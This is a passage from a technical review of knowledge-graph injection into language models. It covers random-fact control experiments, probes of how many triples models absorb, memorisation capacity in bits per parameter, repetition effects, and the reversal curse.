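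| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |
| LUKE, SQuAD | – | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| KnowBERT, WiC | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

On Open Entity, the three versions of ERNIE differ by at most 0.3 points, which is no more than the score varies from run to run. All three are at least 1.5 points above plain BERT. Whatever caused that gain, it was not the facts that came with each sentence. K-BERT and LUKE show the same pattern. (The paper's noise table repeats the matching-fact scores of ERNIE and LUKE in the rows for random facts, but this looks like a copying error and does not affect the conclusion.)

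Some of the other rows are less informative. On TACRED, ERNIE's score varied by about 3.6 points between runs and was below the published score for BERT, so there was no gain to explain. For LUKE, the paper's only baseline is BERT, which is a poor comparison because LUKE builds on RoBERTa.

FewRel is an exception. ERNIE scores 2.25 points lower there with random facts, losing about three quarters of its gain over BERT. Fu and colleagues put this result in an appendix and suspect that the graph gives away the answers. FewRel's relations match those in Wikidata, and in TransE the difference between two entities' vectors indicates their relation, which is what the model has to name. That may make FewRel a poor test of language understanding. But the result shows that ERNIE can use a graph's contents when they bear directly on the question, which does not fit the paper's broader suggestion that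 models treat injected knowledge as noise.

Equal scores in the random-fact test might only mean that the sentence was enough, because a model that receives useless facts during fine-tuning can learn to ignore them. A further experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers compared the predictions of an already trained version of ERNIE when it was given matching entities and when it was given random ones. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the predictions stayed the same. The model had evidently learned to ignore the entity vectors even when they were correct.

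### Injected facts as data augmentation

If the facts do not matter, something else must explain why these models often outperform the models they started from. Fu and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same examples to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere, and one sign is a wide gap between its loss on the training set and its loss on new examples. With ERNIE on Open Entity, matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed this gap. Fu and colleagues give no figures for the gap, and they call their hypothesis "perhaps wild" and one of many possibilities.

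K-BERT is better evidence for this explanation than ERNIE. ERNIE's pretraining had already used the real graph, and nobody removed that part, so its gain over BERT could come from there. K-BERT adds triples to an ordinary BERT only during fine-tuning, and it still gained more than a point from noise.

Noise can also help a model learn facts. In *KItCAT* (2026), researchers corrupted random tokens in a generative model's training documents, and the model then answered questions about those documents better than one trained on clean text. They attribute this to less overfitting, and the loss on new text did stay stable with corruption. A method that injects facts could get part of its gain in the same way, even on a test of recall.

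Fu and colleagues suspect that graphs like Wikidata, with more than 80 million entities, are too large and complex for a model to interpret during fine-tuning. When they added plain triples to the end of a sentence, the difference in results between matching and random facts tended to shrink as the number of triples grew. As a remedy, they built a smaller graph of concepts, which gives only an entity's title, its type from Wikidata and a broader concept from WordNet. For Grumpy Cat, the added triple is (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal).

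| Test | BERT alone | Matching concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |

The right concepts now beat random ones on every test, but the evidence for the remedy is weak. On Open Entity, the difference is still smaller than the variation between runs. On TACRED, the score with random concepts varied by almost nine points, so a few failed runs may account for most of the difference between right and random concepts. The right concepts beat plain BERT there by only half a point. FewRel shows a clear benefit, although part of the wider gap comes from random concepts pushing the score below BERT's. The right concepts also do no better there than ERNIE's ordinary vectors did.

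In a last test on 50 examples from TACRED, ChatGPT answered 44 correctly with no added facts, 44 with Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts. The difference of two examples could easily be chance, and the test had no version with random concepts.

### How many triples a model takes in

Swapping the facts tests their effect on a score. In *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022) instead looked for evidence of individual triples inside ERNIE and K-Adapter. They compared the vector that a model computes for an entity's name before and after the injection. If K-Adapter has learned that the economist Adam Smith was born in Kirkcaldy, its vector for Smith should contain information about Kirkcaldy that RoBERTa's did not.

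To measure this, they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the new vectors from the old ones. For each entity i, the probe computes

zᵢ = g( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · h(xⱼ) ), where Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

The sum covers the entity itself and its neighbours in the graph. The xⱼ are the old vectors, g and h are learned functions, and the weights aᵢⱼ show how much each neighbour contributes. Training adjusts the probe until its output zᵢ carries as much information as possible about the new vector. If a neighbour's weight exceeds 0.1, the triple linking it to the entity counts as integrated.

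By this measure, K-Adapter integrated 28.9% of its triples. Hou and colleagues report about 20–30% for both models, but their detailed tables for ERNIE count entities instead of triples, with 62% integrated in one table and 68% in another. K-Adapter integrated less than 0.01% of triples about dates of birth and death, compared with 11% of those about places of birth. The number of training sentences for a triple was not correlated with its weight (−0.0055), and Hou and colleagues conclude that a larger training corpus alone would not improve the injection.

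The threshold of 0.1 has no theoretical basis. Hou and colleagues say they chose it heuristically and that others may prefer a different one. The choice matters a good deal, since Adam Smith's birthplace just passes with a weight of 0.108, while the location of the Mauna Kea Observatory in Hawaii fails with 0.060.

The threshold is also biased against well-connected entities. An entity's weights sum to one, so at most nine can exceed 0.1. If an entity has 100 neighbours, at least 91 of those links must count as not integrated, however well the model has learned them. This probably explains some of the paper's other findings. K-Adapter appeared to integrate 59% of the triples between entities with a single connection but only 24% of those between entities with many, and 0.12% for the relation "country". The threshold may also explain why the paper found no correlation with the number of sentences,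 because well-known entities tend to have both more sentences and more neighbours to share the weight. Kandpal and colleagues, who tested models' answers instead of their vectors, found that accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents.

The result for dates does not depend on the threshold. Barack Obama's birth date has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻³¹. One setting sharpens the differences between weights and so exaggerates how small this number is, but a gap this large would probably remain under a different setting. K-Adapter may have failed to store dates because it was trained only to name relations, which a model can do by recognising "was born on" without storing the date that follows.

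Hou and colleagues checked the probe in several ways, most convincingly by retraining both models with only the material that the probe had marked as integrated. Retrained on about a tenth of its sentences, K-Adapter scored 75.95 on Open Entity, compared with 75.94 for the full version. On FIGER, another entity-typing set, it scored 76.59 compared with 76.69. When the researchers removed the integrated material instead, the models did worse on FIGER. So the probe seems to find the part of the training that matters for entity typing, and the other nine tenths of K-Adapter's sentences made almost no difference to those scores.

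In another check, the researchers removed test examples about integrated entities. ERNIE's score on Open Entity fell by nearly 23 points, while K-Adapter's fell by only 0.35.

The probe also ignores the names of relations, so it cannot distinguish a birthplace from a place of death. It counts a triple as "integrated" when the two entities have become closely enough associated in the model's vectors to pass a threshold. The model may still be unable to state that fact, and it may be able to state others that fall below the threshold. The models' small gains on LAMA make it plausible that they took in few facts, but the 30% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many.

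### Tests that require the facts

Supporters of knowledge injection can fairly object that the random-fact experiments covered a limited range of methods and tasks. Fu and colleagues changed only what the models received during fine-tuning and testing. They left out injection during pretraining, partly because of its cost, though they grant that it has had some success and cite *KEPLER* among others. Their tasks also hardly call for recall. A model that has to find the disease names in a medical abstract is given the text, so knowing more about the diseases may not help.

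The results are very different in tests that do require the facts. SKILL's training on film triples raised one-hop accuracy by 47 points, while training on web text alone did not help. Noise could not explain this gain, because it cannot teach a model which films an actor appeared in. When KARLA's developers swapped the facts in its graph, the model's answers matched the altered facts almost every time, which is strong, direct evidence that the content of the graph determined the answers.

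Both tests took their questions from the same graph as the facts. An earlier experiment by Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, suggests how much this matters. They trained models that use ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, to answer multiple-choice questions. They then froze the models and altered every connection in the graph. The table shows the accuracy of one of their two models.

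| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate baseline) | 53.41 | 62.00 |
| Original | 56.87 | 66.80 |
| Each relation replaced by an implausible one | 53.42 | 66.80 |
| Implausible relations chosen to keep accuracy high | 55.21 | 67.30 |
| All but ten connections deleted | 52.21 | 66.80 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the model kept its whole advantage over the baseline after the researchers deleted almost the entire graph, so the gain there can't have come from looking at the facts during the test. On CommonsenseQA, the simpler alterations removed the gain, but the model kept about half of it when the researchers trained a program to pick implausible relations that kept accuracy high. The facts probably matter more on this test because its writers built the questions from ConceptNet.

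Therefore, only the small gains on broad tests remain doubtful. SKILL's largest model, for example, beat its web-text control by less than 3 points on TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. Fu and colleagues got gains of a similar size from irrelevant facts, though on other tasks and with smaller models.

### Random facts in generative models

Nearly all the models in these experiments descend from BERT. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *KnowLA*, ran a similar control on a generative model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They added a layer that mixes graph embeddings for the entities in a question into the model's internal state, and trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. For the control, they replaced the embeddings with random vectors. They tested the model on WebQSP and TriviaQA as closed-book questions, scored more leniently than by exact match, and on CommonsenseQA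 and BBH as multiple choice.

| Vectors in the added layer | WebQSP | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 67.55 | 68.70 | 56.92 | 28.93 |
| Random | 67.68 | 69.34 | 57.49 | 29.26 |
| Wikidata | 67.49 | 68.92 | 57.90 | 29.39 |
| WordNet | 67.43 | 69.27 | 58.07 | 30.00 |
| ConceptNet | 68.12 | 69.40 | 58.39 | 30.19 |

In the multiple-choice tests, every real graph beat the random vectors. In the closed-book tests, random vectors did better than Wikidata, the graph with the most relevant facts, and on TriviaQA they produced about nine tenths of the best graph's gain. The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

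Luo and colleagues believe that the embeddings help the model use knowledge it already has. For example, with ConceptNet's vectors, it correctly answered that the snark in Lewis Carroll's poem turned into a Boojum, although ConceptNet has no entry for "Boojum". Their interpretation is reasonable, but the results with random vectors suggest that the model may not need a graph for this. If they are right, the closed-book gains are also not evidence that the model learned new facts.

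Luo and colleagues did not train the model to state any triples, so their control does not test the approach of SKILL or PretrainRL. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply a random-fact or shuffled-fact control to a generative language model with facts trained into its weights. The nearest recent work is in other settings. In *KnowsTFM* (2026), a biomedical graph improved the fine-tuning of a small model for tabular data, but a random graph with the same number of connections gave statistically indistinguishable results.

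Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, put triples about battery materials into the prompts of three language models and asked them to propose solutions to 100 research problems. They measured the share of the graph's objects that appeared in each proposal. With the real graph, this share was 29 percentage points higher than with a random graph for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.8 points higher for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.8 points higher for Mistral 7B. The benefit of relevant facts varied widely between models, at least when the facts were in the prompt, so results from one small model don't reliably predict how another model will use a graph.

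For facts in the weights, a suitable control would be a second copy of the model trained on the same triples with the objects shuffled within each relation, so that each person is paired with someone else's birthplace, for example. The names, relations, format and amount of training would stay the same. Shuffled triples are mostly false and might themselves do harm, so a third copy would need to be trained on neutral text of the same length. If the copy trained on shuffled triples matched the one trained on true triples on a broad test such as TriviaQA, the facts could not have caused the gain.

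## How many facts a model can store, and at what cost

Training facts into a model's weights can help only if the model has enough capacity to store them and is trained on each one often enough to recall it. Useful graphs contain tens or hundreds of millions of triples, so either requirement could make the approach impractical. Hron, Culp and colleagues studied both requirements in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) by training models only on triples.

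### Training on Google's Knowledge Graph

A Google DeepMind team trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on Google's Knowledge Graph. They trained each model from scratch and used no other text, so they knew exactly which facts were in its training data and could check every answer. They wrote each triple as a short string, with markers before the subject, relation and object, and trained the models to predict the next word. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and had it predict the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the graph listed no such object for that subject and relation.

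The training sets were a 1% sample of the graph (about 6.5 million triples), a 10% sample, and the full graph (about 556 million triples). The researchers held back about 19,000 triples on subjects absent from the training data, so that a model couldn't work out someone's age, for example, from a birth date it saw in training.

Web text repeats well-known facts many times, but in this training data each fact appeared only once per pass. The models needed 20 or more passes to get close to the lowest error rate for their size, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one pass or a few. Even then, the largest model, trained longest on the 1% sample, gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. On unseen facts, every model was wrong at least half the time, since facts such as an album's track names can't be inferred from other triples. Very long training made the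 results on unseen facts worse.

With the same model size and number of passes, error rates were higher for the 10% sample than for the 1% sample. More text normally improves a language model, probably because ordinary text repeats facts and patterns, but a new triple mostly adds another fact to memorise. The models with the fewest errors were about ten times larger than the usual rule for efficient training recommends for that amount of text. The team trained on the whole graph for at most two passes, so the experiment doesn't show what memorising all of it would take.

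### Temperature, precision and recall

The 5% error rate depends on how the model picks its answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model gives a one-word answer i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it picks that answer with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples answers from its own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it always picks its most probable answer. Lowering T toward 0 reduced the error rate from about 5% to about 1.5%, so most of the errors seem to have come from random sampling rather than missing facts.

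Sampling at temperature 0 improves precision but lowers recall when a question has several right answers, such as the tracks on an album. Hron and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and measured recall as the share of the right answers that came up at least once. If an album has ten tracks and the model names the same correct track 16 times at temperature 0, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. At a higher temperature, it names more of the tracks, along with some that are not on the album. Sampling at temperature 0 should reduce recall only slightly for a birth date, which has one right value.

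### Detecting the remaining errors

The team then trained detectors to recognise the models' wrong answers. In the most successful version, a copy of the language model read the subject, the relation and the proposed object, and judged whether the object was wrong. The researchers scored the detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged, across all thresholds. Detectors for larger language models scored lower, and the paper concludes that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

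That conclusion needs a qualification because the paper's measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although the paper describes it as independent of this. For example, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 25 right ones, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones, so the figure drops to 46% even though the detector is just as good at telling right from wrong.

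The experiment is weak evidence that larger models' errors are harder to recognise. Larger models made fewer errors, which would have lowered their detectors' scores even if the errors had been just as easy to recognise. Hron and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that this imbalance between correct and incorrect answers strongly affected the results. The lower scores still matter to users, because a detector raises more false alarms for every error it finds when the model is more accurate.

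### How often to repeat a fact

Developers mix facts into ordinary text and have to decide how often to repeat them. Lv and colleagues turned 28,108 Wikidata triples about capitals, colours, industries, locations, materials and shapes into sentences with fixed patterns, such as "The capital of X is Y". They inserted every sentence between 10 and 10,000 times into 58 billion tokens of educational web text, after removing paragraphs that contained all the words of any triple. They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch.

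Recall rose with the number of insertions and then fell. At the highest numbers, the models did worse than models that had received no insertions, which Lv and colleagues call memory collapse. Larger models had better recall at the same number of insertions, but they reached their peak at a lower number. The researchers tried five formulas and chose the one that fitted best:

P(F) = a · F^b · exp(−c · F)

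P is the share of questions answered correctly, F is the number of insertions per fact, and a, b and c are positive constants fitted for each model. The factor F^b represents the benefit of repetition and exp(−c · F) the harm. The peak is easiest to find from the logarithm:

ln P = ln a + b · ln F − c · F

Its slope is b/F − c. The slope is positive when F is small and negative when F is large, and it equals zero at

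F = b/c

With invented values of a = 0.35, b = 0.1 and c = 0.0005, the best number of insertions is 0.1/0.0005 = 200. The formula predicts an accuracy of 44% with 10 insertions, 54% with 200, 42% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 10,000.

The last figure shows a weakness in the formula, which falls to zero at both ends. Each test question had four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should still get about 25% right. The formula can therefore describe only the region around the peak, where Lv and colleagues concentrated their measurements.

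A second formula predicts the best number of insertions for models too expensive to test:

F_best = A / C^α + E, where C = 6 · N · D

C is the computation used in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and A, α and E are fitted constants. The formula gives a lower best number of insertions as C grows, which matches the results for larger models. But when the researchers increased the training text to 75 and 100 billion tokens, which also raises C, the best number went up. Constants fitted for one amount of text therefore can't be used for another.

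The test itself may also have contributed to the collapse. Lv and colleagues appended each of the four options to the question and counted the one with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model generate an answer. In their example, the four perplexities range only from 47.7 to 52.1, so a small disturbance could change the result. The questions are also worded differently from the inserted sentences, and a model that has seen "The capital of X is Y" thousands of times may have learned the fact only in those exact words. The team tried 10 and 100 different patterns per relation and found little difference except in very small models, but they tested this with only 100 insertions per fact, so it is unknown whether varied wording would prevent the collapse at higher numbers.

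In other experiments, heavy repetition helped. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models with up to half a billion parameters on a table of company records. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could reproduce with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew with the number of passes through the data and levelled off at about 1,000 passes, with no collapse. Below about 35 passes, the models could reproduce almost nothing at that level of accuracy. These models trained only on facts and answered in the same wording they had learned, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But b/c is evidently the best number of repetitions for one training mixture and one test, not a general limit.

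### Bits per parameter

Some facts contain more information than others, so researchers usually measure storage in bits rather than by counting facts. Choosing one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a fact with two possible values takes 1 bit, and a birth date with 67,200 possible values takes about 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created profiles of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These details amount to 47.6 bits per person. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies containing these details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the number and width of their layers. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter.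 When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could store the details of about 42 million such people (2 billion bits divided by 47.6 bits per person), ignoring the bits needed to store their names. If each fact appeared 100 times in training, the model could store about 21 million.

These figures apply to training text that contains nothing else, and capacity can fall sharply when other text is added. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20, which would leave the billion-parameter model with facts about roughly one million people. Repeating the useful facts more often recovered most of the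 loss. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Very repetitive filler did not reduce capacity. These results suggest that labelling each verbalised triple with its source is a simple precaution when mixing triples into web text.

Compressing a model's weights can also reduce how many facts it can store. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 didn't affect capacity, but 4-bit weights reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, lost little capacity. One design used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

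Later measurements give different figures. Morris and seven co-authors (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models and kept that figure in the version presented at ICML in 2026. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examined adapters, which many developers train instead of the whole model. An adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter.

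| Measurement | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Invented biographies | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Data with no pattern to learn | 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences | at least 2.00 |

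The best estimate for facts is still about 2 bits per parameter, because it comes from names and attributes like those in a knowledge graph. The higher figure of 3.6 comes from models memorizing random noise, which doesn't require them to answer questions about it. All these figures assume good conditions, so developers should usually expect less.

Extra computation does not seem to increase capacity. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites evidence that running the same layers several times leaves capacity unchanged. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its dimension, the length of the vectors it works with. For arbitrary facts, this growth can't continue without limit unless the precision of the weights or some other part of the model grows as well,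 because a model cannot store more bits than its weights contain.

The capacity estimates also help interpret the errors made by Hron and colleagues' models. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters for 6.5 million triples, or about 250 parameters per triple. At 1 bit per parameter, it could store about 250 bits per triple. A triple was about 13 tokens long, so at an assumed 15 bits per token, even a word-for-word copy should need only about 200 bits. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to have caused the remaining errors. The same is probably true of K-Adapter, which learned almost no dates. If its 42 million added parameters could hold 2 bits each, they had room for about five million birth dates.

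### How large a graph would fit

Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. Extrapolating from small models, they estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, which they considered almost implausible. But they took Wikidata to contain 15 billion triples, over 300 times the 45 million in the KELM corpus. Their figure probably includes labels, references and other records that nobody would ask a model about.

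Their estimate works out at about 67 parameters per triple. The table applies this rate to the graphs in earlier experiments.

| Graph | Triples | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikidata, as used for KELM | 45 million | 3 billion |
| YAGO, as used for KARLA | 109 million | 7 billion |
| Google's Knowledge Graph, as used by Hron and colleagues | 556 million | 37 billion |
| Wikidata, as counted by Lu and colleagues | 15 billion | 1,000 billion |

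These are rough minimums, since the rate comes from much smaller models that had nothing else to learn. Still, a graph of useful size should fit into a model that many organisations can run. Repetition also looks practical for a graph the size of YAGO. At 13 tokens per triple, 100 passes through it take about 140 billion tokens, a small part of the trillions that developers use for pretraining. The same number of passes through 15 billion triples would take nearly 20 trillion tokens, about as many as the entire pretraining of a large model.

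Some facts need more capacity than estimated in the table. Lu and colleagues found that a model stores a fact and its reverse separately. Learning to name a company's registration number and learning to name the company from the number took as much room as two unrelated facts. A fact that follows from two others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took up its own space, but closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and type code, shared storage. Facts learned later also overwrote many of the earlier ones. Adding a graph at the end of training may therefore make a model forget other facts, in addition to the damage to general skills that narrow fine-tuning can cause.

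If a model can't store all the facts in its training text, it may be better to leave some out. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, showed that when the text contains more information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows, especially if some facts are much more frequent than others. They used the training loss to select fewer facts and even out how often those facts appear. A model with 110 million parameters trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as with standard training, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

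With standard training, a model more than ten times larger than the small one memorised only about 1.3 times as many facts. Most of its extra capacity must have gone unused or been used for other things. The number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size only when training repeats each fact often enough.

### What happens when room runs out

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that, in an idealised setting, a model with too little memory achieves the lowest average training loss by giving high confidence to every true statement and equally high confidence to some false ones. This uses memory more efficiently than forgetting some facts and expressing uncertainty about them. In their setting, the model assigns a confidence score to each plausible statement, and it has seen all the true statements, which are random and very rare.

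The trade-off has a simple form. To accept every true statement and no more than a share ε of the false ones, a model needs at least

log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

With 5 bits per birthday, for example, the best possible model would still accept 1 in 32 wrong dates, or about 11 of the 364 for each person. With 10 bits it would accept about 1 in 1,000, so for most people no wrong date would pass. Applying a stricter threshold to the same scores does not overcome this limit, because it also rejects true statements.

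*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that general rules compete with individual facts for the same memory, so a model can learn the rules well and still hallucinate about the facts. In their experiments, this competition was weaker in larger models. The theory assumes random facts and perfect training, so it gives no error rate for a real model. Guo and Li argue that the theory supports both further training on facts, which tends to make a model devote more memory to them, and looking facts up in an outside source, which removes the memory limit.

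### What the scale of current models changes

The largest model with published weights now has 1.6 trillion parameters, which exceeds the size that Lu and colleagues considered implausible in 2024. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold far more than any graph used in the experiments on knowledge injection. Storage capacity is therefore no longer an objection to training models of this size on a useful graph, though it still matters for small models that run on phones or laptops.

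Model size still matters for rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions that ranged from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited scientists. Among 93 open models, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, and model size explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use at one time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results would suggest. Even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably name both the field and a real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

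The study also found no clear sign that newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, the estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li removed any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably exaggerates the link between size and knowledge. This filter should have less effect on the comparison between newer and older models.

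Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against databases. For 16 models with known sizes between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text, and σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation, and 74–94% within a single family of models. It implies that more text about a topic can partly make up for a smaller model. Developers can use a graph to add such text for chosen facts, but S counts different works, not repetitions of the same fact, so they can't use the formula to work out how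 many repetitions would replace a given number of parameters.

Capacity is no longer the main obstacle to recalling well-documented facts in the largest models. Calderon and colleagues found that these models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested but often failed to recall them.

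## Whether a memorised fact can be used in new questions

A model can store a fact and still fail to use it, and next-word training makes this likely. Training a model on the line "Dante, born in, Florence" makes "Florence" more probable after the words "Dante, born in". The question "Which city did Dante come from?" puts different words before the answer. A question that asks which poet was born in Florence needs the answer "Dante", which the training line never required the model to predict. To name the river that runs through Dante's birthplace, the model has to use "Florence" to reach another fact. Researchers have studied these failures mostly with invented facts, which a model cannot have learned elsewhere.

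### Rewording

In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The biographies gave much the same details as those in their experiments on storage capacity, always in the same order, starting with the birth date. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on this text alone until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, of which it answered 9.7% correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed.

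More varied biographies solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time at points earlier than the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person, so a question containing only the name didn't give it enough information to recall the employer. When the model had been trained on varied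 biographies, the classifiers could read almost every detail as soon as the name appeared. Birth dates fit this explanation, because they came straight after the name and the model trained on single biographies got 33% of them right.

This favours triples, which always put the subject's full name next to the object. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced "he" and "she" with the full name in every sentence, in more than half of cases the classifier could identify the employer early, even with one biography per person. A bare triple therefore avoids much of the problem, which may be one reason SKILL's film triples worked so well on one-hop questions.

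Adding questions during the main training also helped. A model that trained on the single biographies together with questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. But BERT-style models could not extract most facts longer than one word, no matter how varied the text was. Most of the entity-signal methods were built on BERT, so this weakness may have limited their recall too.

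*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and also treats varied text as crucial. But *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) found that models already trained on ordinary text need much less variety. The researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, the model answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts correctly. They then fine-tuned it once on half of the facts, using a single wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy rose to 76%, averaged over ten wordings not used in training.

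For facts about authors, one example question brought accuracy to about 75%. Accuracy also rose with more thorough memorisation, from 35% for models that had gone through the author facts three times before fine-tuning to 98% for those that had gone through them 20 times. The effect held for eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test covered only a few hundred facts, but the result suggests that a pretrained model can already handle many wordings of a question, such as one asking for someone's mother, and only has to connect them to the stored facts. Models seem to need many wordings in training mainly when they learn language and facts together from scratch.

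### Reversal

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. The table shows how often the model answered new questions correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
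|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak association in the reverse direction. Adding other facts in both orders did not teach it the general pattern, and neither did a larger dataset. Rewording, which helped greatly in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, does not help here if every version keeps the same order.

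Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This test is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store facts rather than in their ability to reason logically.

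The training objective explains most of this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, with Llama, which learns by predicting the next word. GLM answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, and Llama answered none. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a fact and its reverse take up twice the space of the fact alone.

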